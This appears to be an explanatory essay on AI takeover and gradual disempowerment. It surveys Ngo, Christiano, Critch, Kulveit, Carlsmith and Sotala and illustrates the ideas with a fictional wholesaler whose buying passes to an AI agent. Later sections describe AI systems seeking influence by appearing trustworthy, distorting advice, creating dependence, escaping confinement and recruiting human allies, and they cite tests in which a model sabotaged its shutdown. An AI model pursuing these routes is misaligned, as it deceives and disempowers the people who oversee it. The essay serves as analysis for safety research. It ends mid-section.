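# How AI systems could gain control of companies and institutions, and why humans would lose power if outcompeted at strategic work

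## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have described several ways humans might lose control of their future. In one of them, AI systems come to run companies, government departments and other institutions without a sudden takeover, because people appoint them or they work their way in. Humans lose power because they are worse than the AI systems at the work that determines who holds it. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, stated the claim this way in the chapter on control in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020).

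Ngo writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, including long-term planning. In his account, AGIs gain influence by "taking or being given control" of companies and institutions, while humans fall behind because they are "less competitive at strategically important tasks". Influence is the ability to change what companies, governments or markets do, with or without a formal title. Strategic tasks are those where the quality of the work decides who holds power. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of Ngo's text by another writer, gives political decision-making, coordination and the creation of new technology as examples. Persuasion, negotiation and planning also count. "Competitive" refers to humans' ability relative to AGIs, so a human negotiator could stay as good as before and still lose influence.

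The claim is the last step of a longer argument. Ngo reasons that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will autonomously pursue large-scale, long-term goals, that those goals will by default differ from what people want, and that the AIs would then gain control of humanity's future. He calls this the second species argument because humans would become the second most powerful species on Earth, in roughly the same position relative to AGI as gorillas are now relative to humans. He was most confident in the first step, and next most confident that the last would follow if the others held, but he thought people could reasonably disagree about all of them.

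### Two families of disaster

Ngo sorts the more compelling disaster scenarios into two families. In one, many AI systems gain influence inside the existing economy and political system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes such a scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019), and the economist Robin Hanson describes another, in which software emulations of human minds come to dominate the economy. No single system takes over the world in either scenario. Ngo compares the result to large corporations, which already amass power even when most people disapprove of their goals. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order or leak a document, and an organisation of AGIs would lack that internal pressure towards human values.

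The other family comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI could threaten human existence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In their scenario, a single AGI makes a technological breakthrough in a field such as nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking, and uses it to seize control with little help from the wider economy. This requires one system to get so far ahead, so quickly, that nobody else has the technology when it acts. The claim about companies and institutions belongs with the arguments of Christiano and Hanson, and it does not assume such a rapid lead.

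*Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* reprints an exchange between Ngo and the philosopher Will MacAskill that makes a similar distinction. MacAskill found it "pretty uncontroversial" that history will at some point become mainly the story of what AI systems do, and that their goals, or the path that emerges from their interactions, will probably not be what present-day readers want. He found three claims that people often add highly controversial: that the change comes within our lifetimes, that it is fast, and that it ends with one AI agent more powerful than all the others combined. Ngo replied that he was defending the modest version. He thought a transition of less than a decade was fairly plausible, and did not think his arguments depended much on whether it took closer to a month or ten years.

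Even the modest version can end abruptly, in what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. Many AI systems stop serving humans at about the same time, because their failures share a cause or because the systems react to one another. The slow ending is now called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as they are replaced step by step, without any AI plotting to bring this about. In 2020, Ngo classed Christiano's slow version as a structural change, like the centralisation of economic power, and was inclined to give such arguments little credence until someone had explored them much more thoroughly. The phrase "being given control" therefore includes scenarios that Ngo largely left others to examine.

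### Why intelligence alone does not bring power

A more intelligent party does not automatically end up in charge. Ngo imagines sending one modern human back to the stone age with only present-day knowledge, and very much doubts that this person could take over that world. The visitor would know that steel and antibiotics are possible, but would have no mine, furnace, laboratory or colleagues, would need to sleep, and might be killed in an early quarrel.

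Unlike the visitor, an AGI would be software, a point Ngo keeps returning to. A developer that has trained one system can run copies of it on as many computers as it can pay for, and every copy has the same skills. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo said that copying a trained model is very cheap. He also offered another thought experiment, in which 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists think a thousand times faster, with computers sped up to match. They would do five hundred years of work in six months. Ngo conceded that such a group would have trouble engaging with the outside world, which is a milder form of the visitor's difficulty. An AI that already has a position in a company has less of that trouble, because the company supplies the money, staff and machines.

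Ngo argues that greater intelligence leads to power through large-scale coordination and new technology. Both helped humans take over the planet, and both contributed to later shifts of power such as the industrial revolution. The relevant comparison is between humans, together with any AIs that share their aims, and AIs that pursue other aims. If the AIs with other aims are much better at coordinating and inventing, Ngo expects them to build up more resources, unless people place strong constraints on them or they fail to work together. Copies of an AI share skills, but Ngo notes in the chapter on goals and agency of *AGI safety from first principles* that AIs that competed during training may learn to seek influence in order to beat each other, which would undermine them as a group.

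Ngo does not think that taking over the world would be easy, because people who notice they are losing power generally try to keep it. He thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent AI systems are, how tightly people constrain the systems they deploy, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically.

### The argument as numbered premises

Ngo does not number the steps by which humans would lose out inside companies and institutions. With some help from later work, they run like this:

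1. AI becomes better than humans at strategic tasks.
2. Competition between organisations, or the AI's own efforts, puts AI into positions of control.
3. Humans keep power only while AI needs them, while they can impose costs on it, or while its goals give weight to their interests.
4. As AI improves, it needs humans less, and the costs they can impose on it shrink relative to what it can produce.
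5. The outcome therefore depends on the goals of the AI, or on the goals of whoever controls it.

An AI that could answer letters and write code better than any human would still not satisfy premise 1 if it could not run a company for a year. Ngo told Filan that he expected AI to beat humans at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, then an hour, then possibly a day, before it could do the "strategically vital tasks that take six months or a year", such as long-term research or starting a company. His rough guess was that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard to achieve as the one before. Whether AI outcompetes humans also depends on whether the humans have AI help. A chief executive with an obedient AI adviser might be able to compete with an AI-run rival that would ruin her without that adviser.

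The positions of control in premise 2 go to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as email, code and payments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an artificial agent more abstractly as, very roughly, a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. People normally bring in such a system by delegating decisions to it while keeping the right to take them back. They can keep that right after losing the ability to use it, which is why economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is held by whoever has the knowledge and actually makes the decision. For example, a board that approves every plan its AI submits because no director can judge the plans still has formal authority but has lost real authority.

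The board might put up with this because a company that waits for its directors to understand each plan may lose its market to competitors. Whether the AI itself seeks power is a separate question. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes AIs that pursue power because it serves some other goal, AIs that want power for its own sake, and AIs that gain power without aiming at it, for example because humans gave it to them. Influence-seeking, a term Ngo takes from Christiano, is behaviour that gains or keeps influence because influence helps with many different goals, though Ngo also uses it to include wanting power for its own sake. The concept draws on Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, according to which some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals.

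Ngo limited that thesis to AIs whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from more power, and which pursue the intermediate goals even when this leads to extreme outcomes. An AI with small-scale goals, or with the goal of remaining subordinate to humans, might never seek influence. But premise 2 does not require influence-seeking to be common. One of Ngo's examples is an agent that accumulates power by playing the stock market very well, with no understanding of how its trades affect society.

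The closest source for premise 3 is Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which treats humans and AI as two parties to a bargain. They need not actually negotiate, as long as what each side does affects the other. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Leverage is what a party can withhold from the other, or the harm it can impose, if they do not agree. Dockers who stop unloading ships are withholding labour, and if they also block the harbour gate they are imposing harm. In Mohseni's account, humans have leverage over AI while it depends on what they supply, including labour, institutions and infrastructure, or while they can harm it if bargaining fails. Once both kinds of leverage have gone, only care remains, which here means the weight that an AI's goals give to how humans fare and does not imply that the AI has feelings.

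Mohseni asks whether humans end up better off than they were before AI, whereas Ngo is concerned with power, by which he meant "being able to decide how the world goes". Premise 3 uses the word in Ngo's sense. People can be well off without deciding anything. Filan asked Ngo whether anyone should be very afraid of a future in which the economy carries on more or less as normal, except that everyone pays half their income to "AGI overlords". Ngo thought so, much as gorillas should have been afraid if someone had told them that humans would take over the world. Some humans might turn out to be kind to gorillas, but the gorillas had no strong reason to expect it.

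Mohseni assumes premise 4 rather than deriving it. AI would stop depending on humans if it could do all the work that humans do and if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. The dependence might continue if new tasks for humans keep appearing. A threat to impose a fixed loss matters less to a party that produces more every year, so human threats would have to grow as fast as AI's capability to remain effective. If premise 4 is false, humans could keep a strong bargaining position however capable AI became, and the argument would fail.

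Premise 5 brings in misalignment, in which an AI acts on goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Most of Ngo's text is about this danger, but most people could lose power even if AI were aligned. Ngo uses "aligned" to mean, to a first approximation, "obedient", and an obedient AI obeys a particular person or group. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, everyone else is bargaining with the people who control it, and what everyone else gets depends on how much those people care about them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that human control of AGI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and that plausibly nobody deserves to be trusted with so much. In 2022, roughly half of Ngo's worries were about alignment, a quarter about governance failures related to alignment, and a quarter about misuse or conflict that major technological change might spark.

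Ngo lists four reasons why people reject even the modest claim. Some do not picture AI systems as having goals that differ from their users' goals, and some expect that giving AI the right goals will be easy. Both groups can accept premises 1 to 4 and leave open which humans the AI will serve. Others think that humans will keep enough power over AI for human choices to remain the main influence on what happens, which means denying premise 2 or premise 4. The last reason is compatible with all five premises. It holds that the future may not be quite what anyone now wants but will fall within an acceptable range, much as present society would have surprised our great-great-grandparents without being a disaster by their standards.

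## Scenario analysis: control that people hand over

An organisation can lose control of its own affairs through a series of sensible decisions, none of them intended to give control away. Most work on this possibility consists of scenarios, in which an author reasons step by step through a possible future. A good scenario shows how each step could lead to the next and which steps the outcome depends on. It gives little idea of how likely the whole sequence is, and vivid detail tends to make a story seem more probable than it is.

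### How a firm hands over its buying

Tarn Foods is a fictional wholesaler that buys fruit and vegetables from growers and sells them to shops. Thirty buyers decide each morning how much of each crop to order, from whom and at what price. The firm first gives part of this work to an AI agent, which forecasts what the shops will want and proposes orders. The buyers approve or change each order.

Within a year, Tarn throws away a third less spoiled food. Managers review the orders that buyers changed and find that the changes lost money on average. The buyers have noticed this too, and now approve most proposals after a glance.

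By this point review is the slowest part of the process. The agent has its orders ready at five in the morning, and the buyers finish checking them at nine. Calder, a rival wholesaler, lets its own agent buy without approval, and by nine that agent has bought the best lots. Tarn's managers respond by limiting review to orders above £50,000, and later to a weekly sample. Nobody at the firm thinks of this as giving up control, because the buyers were changing only one order in fifty and the managers can bring back full review whenever they like.

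Over the next few years the buyers retire or find other jobs, and Tarn does not replace them. Junior staff no longer learn to judge a crop or haggle with a grower. Most growers now also sell through their own agents, which settle hundreds of small contracts a day in a format that people find hard to read.

Tarn once promised to keep buying from small local growers, but the agent has dropped most of them because they cost more to deal with. The directors now tell it to take them back. It obeys, and Tarn's costs rise above Calder's. There may be a cheaper way to keep the promise, but nobody on the board knows the trade well enough to tell. Hiring and training new buyers would take two or three years, during which Calder would undercut Tarn. The directors still have every right they had at the start, but they are much less able to use those rights, so they drop the promise and leave the agent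 in charge.

The agent never disobeyed or deceived anyone. Each of Tarn's managers acted reasonably given what Calder was doing, and Calder's managers could justify their decisions by what Tarn was doing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave this family of scenarios its name, predicts the same pressure across the economy, with firms that insist on strict human oversight falling behind those that hand over more. It also gives a reason to think that the loss of skill may begin earlier than it does at Tarn. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. The money that would have gone into training goes into AI instead, so AI replaces people sooner.

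*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that the loss of expertise makes the process irreversible. Once an institution's expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would take years of spending on people while AI systems already do the job, and a rational institution will not pay for that. In Sahoo's simulation, government institutions reach that level within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they adopt safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers reflect the model's assumptions rather than data from real institutions, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not predict when it would happen.

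Tarn could avoid this outcome if it could afford to keep some buyers in reserve. Suppose it would cost £300,000 a year to have five buyers keep trading a tenth of the produce by hand. Tarn can afford that if its annual profit is £4 million, but if competition with Calder has cut the profit to £400,000, the directors will be tempted to let the buyers go. A law requiring every wholesaler to keep such a reserve would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, at least until foreign wholesalers entered the market. Sahoo similarly proposes that governments reserve some important decisions for people, even at a loss of efficiency, because people get worse at deliberating if they don't practise it.

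Tarn's owners may still have some control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. Tarn's owners no longer decide which growers the firm buys from, but if all they want is a profitable wholesaler, they have one. The paper also describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Tarn gave up deciding when it cut review. It lost much of its sensing at the same time, since the directors now learn about the market from the agent's reports. It lost the ability to intervene when the last buyers left.

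### When AI pursues what people can measure

Tarn's directors could count the small growers and see that they had gone, but the first part of *What failure looks like* is about goals that are much harder to check. Machine learning improves a system by trying many strategies and keeping the ones that score well, which works for any goal that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which work. But there is no quick score for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects better AI to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal. For instance, AI will make it much easier to reduce the number of reported crimes, but will help less with preventing crime.

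He then applies this to whole institutions. Companies pursue profit as a stand-in for serving customers, and eventually make most of it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

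People can fix such problems for a while. If a police force makes it hard to complain, a government can survey the victims of crime instead. But as the systems become more complicated, Christiano expects the repairs to become too difficult for human reasoning, so that people hand them to AI as well. That AI also learns by trial and error and pursues something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time and the forces that take control away from them resemble ordinary corporate lobbying.

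This version depends on AI having slightly wrong goals, which Tarn's agent did not have. Commenters on *What failure looks like* doubted that such a state would last. One expected people to solve the problem by default, since they could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Another thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to align AI better and to undo manipulation of the kind already found on social media, while people who could no longer do this would soon lose everything else. Christiano replied that his median expectation was for people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, but that if they failed, the slow phase might last only about a year before an outright takeover.

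### Firms that trade with each other

Tarn still has to sell vegetables to people, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes a group of firms that could do without human customers. The story starts with software that helps managers by analysing a company's finances and communications. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff, and companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Once some of them can build almost anything with robots, the group, which Critch calls the production web, can operate without outside input.

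Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

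Critch tells this story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax the rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and later give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Critch's main point is that every version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or shutting down a single company would therefore not be enough, because competitive pressure would lead another to take its place.

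The story's account of what the companies do with their output is doubtful. A company that served its shareholders faithfully would also automate everything, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would pay the proceeds to its owners, who need farmland and oxygen to survive. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days to yield productive business practices. That sounds like ordinary misalignment, in which case competition led people to deploy systems whose misalignment then killed them.

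Critch's defenders could correctly reply that owners who spend money on human needs will lose out to owners who reinvest everything, but this happens slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their returns and one group reinvests 95%, at the same rate of return. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, the second group's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so its share of total wealth has fallen by a little under a third. At that pace, competition over investment alone would take a very long time to starve anyone. The danger is greater if the owners who reinvest everything can also take the other group's property, by force or by changing the law.

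In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), the workers are emulated human minds, or "ems". As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the book, ems form an enormously productive economy that runs too fast for ordinary humans to compete in. Competition continues among the ems until most of them are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Ems start out with human values, yet humans who are not ems still lose their place in the economy. The details may never matter, because nobody can yet emulate a human brain and AI has developed by a different route. But the scenario gives a reason to doubt that AI with human-like values would be enough to keep existing humans in charge.

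### Why other institutions might not correct the problem

Kulveit and colleagues explain why pushback from voters, governments and public opinion might not work if companies stopped serving people. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the systems depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

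Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most people can buy things like coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. If AI does that work instead, money will no longer go mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. Culture has had a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, pass on and respond to cultural material could keep such an idea going without human followers. States have also depended on people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

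The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

The channels through which a healthy state might repair a damaged economy, or a healthy culture a damaged state, can also spread the damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. If Tarn's former buyers campaigned for a law to protect purchasing jobs, they would face wholesalers with more money for lobbying than before and a good argument that the law would make food more expensive.

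Repairing one system can also move the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so the state gains power over them just as it needs their cooperation less. Voters could demand more direct control over the government, but that would make their beliefs matter more, and AI increasingly shapes those beliefs. The government could regulate AI-made media to protect voters, but that would give it power over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They add that similar incentives to adopt AI affect all three systems at once, so none is likely to stay healthy long enough to help repair the others.

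The scenario depends on the inference that systems which need people less will also serve them less. That seems plausible as a tendency, but institutions can have other reasons to behave well. Laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, and developers might train the AI systems that run an institution to care about the people in it. No society has yet functioned without human labour, so nobody can observe how much of the good behaviour would survive. Kulveit and colleagues call for better measurement, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

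### Correlated automation failure

Heavy reliance on AI can also lead to a sudden collapse. If only Tarn's agent fails, Calder can supply the shops. But suppose Tarn, Calder and all their rivals use copies of the same model, and an unusual combination of events, such as a hard frost during a port strike, leads every copy to make the same mistake on the same morning. The shops' agents respond to short deliveries by hoarding, which makes the shortage worse. A few experienced buyers could have kept food moving by telephone, but the wholesalers let them go years ago.

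The second part of *What failure looks like* describes this kind of cascade across a whole society. It starts with a local shock, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction and make the disturbance worse, which puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Frightened people make further mistakes. Christiano expects society's ability to manage without AI to decline over the years. A crisis temporarily lowers that ability further, so he expects it to first fall too low for recovery during a crisis.

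There may be few warning signs. Christiano points out that a society good at stopping small failures might never experience a medium-sized one, and so might never be willing to accept the sacrifices needed to greatly reduce its dependence on AI. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that when many AI agents are alike, they can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. None raises an alarm, and their agreement makes the system seem to be working well to a human supervisor. A common safeguard is to have another language model check the answers, but this requires the checker to be independent of the agents.

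Dependence alone could make such a failure deadly, though perhaps not permanent. Survivors could switch off the faulty systems and slowly relearn the work, as societies have rebuilt after other disasters. In Christiano's account, the loss is final because some of the systems left running are influence-seeking and too sophisticated to remove. One commenter doubted that such systems would choose to break away together, because the most influential of them would have the most to lose. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, the commenter noted, but that does not make such coups likely. Another replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The first commenter thought the outcome depended on how powerful each system was. Systems about as powerful as companies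 would find it difficult to coordinate against everyone else, but systems as powerful as countries could do so fairly easily.

### Why people might not stop it

Humans have lived alongside powerful organisations with goals of their own for centuries without losing control of the future. This may be partly because, as Ngo points out, employees can refuse orders or leak documents. An AI agent could also refuse if its developers had trained it to, but every copy would probably refuse in the same cases, whereas thirty human buyers would each use their own judgement. But employees also steal, cut corners and seek power for themselves, and owners may well find that AI serves them more faithfully.

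All these scenarios are harder to defend if the AI is faithful to its users. An agent able to run Tarn's purchasing could surely warn the directors that they would soon be unable to manage without it. If it kept quiet to serve its own goals, it would be misaligned in the usual sense. Critics of the production web conclude that aligning each AI with its user would remove most of the danger. Governments would have loyal advisers too, and the most powerful governments already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. They have also so far avoided nuclear war with each other.

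The best reply is that a warning does not remove the pressure. Tarn's agent might tell the directors that less review means less control, and they might cut review anyway because Calder already has. Every board in the industry could want the others to slow down, while none dares to do so alone and competition law makes it risky for them to agree on it. Only a government, or several governments together, could then solve the problem. Governments have handled some kinds of threat better than others. They have avoided nuclear war, which would kill the leaders who started it, but have been slow to act on climate change, whose harm is spread over decades and falls on other people. Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change for most of its course, even if its last stage would threaten everyone.

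Loyal advisers also serve particular people. Tarn's agent works for the owners, who may understand what is happening to the buyers and growers and be content with it. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument that some humans will stay in control than that most will.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists further reasons for doubt. If humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced AI may help it deal with this one. AI systems that are not scheming might cause real problems but not an existential catastrophe. Some people might welcome a future in which benevolent AI runs a flourishing society. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, but still recommends more research into the problem.

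Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers who hardly ever organise to resist, and that the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

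The criticism is fair to the tone of these scenarios but only partly fair to their content. Christiano does mention popular movements for reform, which he expects to be badly directed. He also discusses states that try to slow AI down, and expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest too, and fear that AI would help governments predict and suppress it. Jedlička's historical examples are good evidence that people will fight but weak evidence that they will win, because the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as the critique acknowledges.

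Jedlička has a stronger argument in expecting different countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent, so one large region that kept people in charge would be enough to prevent it. They reply, in effect, that such a region would have to give up some of the economic gains from AI, and that the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people had the least say. How long the region could keep people in charge would depend on the size of those gains and on whether its rivals were content to trade with it.

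## Scenario and legal analysis: control that an AI takes for itself

Tarn's purchasing agent came to run the firm's trade without trying to. An agent that wanted that control could have gained it the same way, and the directors might not have noticed a difference, because an agent that wants to be trusted with more buying has good reason to buy well. The second part of *What failure looks like* is about agents that seek control in this way.

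### Why an AI might seek influence

Training keeps whatever scores well. Christiano argues that once the systems in training understand the world well enough, some may want influence for their own purposes. These will score well too, since doing the task well is a good way to get influence. Suppose a developer trains two candidates for Tarn's job, and both cut spoilage by a third. One wants to reduce spoilage, while the other wants to control as much purchasing as possible and has worked out that low spoilage is how to get that control. Their scores are identical, so the developer cannot use them to choose between the two candidates.

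Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence. One reason to worry is that influence helps with many goals, while the developer's intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system may already behave roughly as intended before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. Later, if it still misunderstands its goal a little, wanting influence slightly more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

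Influence-seeking AI would also be hard to remove. If a developer gives more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Inspectors can catch an influence-seeker only while they understand more than it does. Once AI is ahead of people, people will have to automate the inspection, and the automated inspectors will come from the same sort of training. Christiano thinks the problem could arise without any single training run, for instance if engineers keep adjusting an automated company and retain whatever makes it perform better.

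This argument assumes that the system has goals beyond its current task, and that it can work out how its behaviour now will affect its position later. An agent that cares only about today's orders gains nothing from being trusted next year. The argument also assumes that developers have little evidence of a system's goals except its behaviour. If researchers could reliably determine those goals from the system's internal workings, a developer could reject the second candidate despite its excellent score.

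If the assumptions hold, a long record of good service is weak evidence of good intentions. An influence-seeking system does best by serving people well for as long as they reward good performance and can replace systems that disappoint them. After a correlated automation failure from which people cannot recover, it would gain more by securing influence than by keeping the goodwill of institutions that no longer work. But Christiano expects some systems to misbehave earlier. An automated company might take the money and run, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down.

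The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar worry without relying on what training selects. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses this definition and gives money as an example. Money, computers and freedom from interruption could help an agent cure malaria or corner the onion market. So, as in Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, an agent that plans well will by default have a reason to gain power and keep it.

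Carlsmith considers only AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that building ones that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy. To end in catastrophe, the power-seeking must grow until it permanently disempowers almost everyone. In April 2021, Carlsmith gave each of six premises a rough probability and put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He called the original estimate highly unstable, and both figures predate today's AI agents.

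The argument's weak point is the step from "useful" to "worth pursuing". An agent booking a flight could in principle use a million pounds, but getting the money would delay the booking and might lead its user to switch it off. This is why Ngo's restriction to goals large enough to benefit from more power matters. Carlsmith also finds the comparison with apes "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. People also control much of how they train AI, unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution.

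Evidence from real systems is limited. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. These results fit a system that places some value on continuing to run, but a system whose behaviour changes with a single word does not appear to be carrying out a long-term plan. Resisting a shutdown command is also a much smaller step than working one's way into the management of a company.

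### Ways into a position

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power permits, and will not resist when people step in. That limit offers less protection if people have already given the system control of an industry. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, treats people handing control to an AI and an AI taking it as alternatives within one scheme. He complains that most discussion had followed a single story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that such a specific story was unlikely. Sotala instead lists several possibilities at each step, so that ruling out one of them does not rule out disaster.

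Sotala's scheme sorts scenarios by how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it has to be before it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several. An AI can become free by escaping, or its owners can release it. They might do so under competitive pressure, for criminal or terrorist purposes, because they think it is owed freedom, because they are confident it is safe, or because they are desperate, perhaps close to death. An AI can also stay formally confined but control decisions in practice. He imagines a company whose AI only gives advice but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

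An AI could take any of these routes without being better than humans at everything. Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for the skills that make an AI dangerous in a given situation, and points out that someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. For a position in a company, the crucial capabilities are probably commercial judgement and persuasion, and an AI might do very well with these even if it were very bad at biology.

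Money gives an AI the most options. An AI could earn it by selling a service, or invest what its owners have entrusted to it. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that digital currency lets software do business on its own behalf without a bank. The AI could then pay for whatever it cannot do itself. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, describes online businesses that accept digital payments and contract with people for the physical work. These people need not know or care who they are working for. But ordinary profit is a slow way to gain power in a competitive market, because rivals with equally good AI will compete the profit away.

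Becoming a supplier that others depend on may be quicker. Suppose one AI-run firm schedules deliveries for half the wholesalers in a country, and each would need three months to change to another system. The firm can ask for better terms, and later for more data or a say in what they stock. Some AI agents running simulated businesses have tried to make rivals dependent on them in this way. Customers have long protected themselves by keeping a second supplier, even at some cost. That defence could fail when margins are thin, as Tarn's difficulty in paying for five spare buyers suggests.

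An AI can give advice more easily than it can make deliveries, and advice reaches people with far more power than a wholesaler. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to begin with policy recommendations that seem reasonable, so that officials consult them more widely. An adviser that is nearly always right can greatly influence decisions by slightly distorting the truth on a few occasions. A minister can protect herself by consulting advisers that would not all distort it in the same direction, but this is harder if every department uses copies of one model.

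Sotala argues that where there are several AIs, one might use the position it had gained before it was sure of winning, although the usual view is that it would cooperate until then. If a rival may move first, an AI might do better by acting early, even with slim chances, than by waiting until its chances are slimmer. Out-of-control systems might then do catastrophic damage before people contained them. Early attempts would also give people a warning that they would not get from Christiano's patient influence-seekers.

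### Human allies

An AI seeking a position can look for people who would benefit if it got one. Christiano expects many humans to sympathise with the AI systems in a conflict. Others would side with an AI out of self-interest. For example, a minority shareholder who wants to oust the chief executive might welcome an AI's help without asking what it would require in return.

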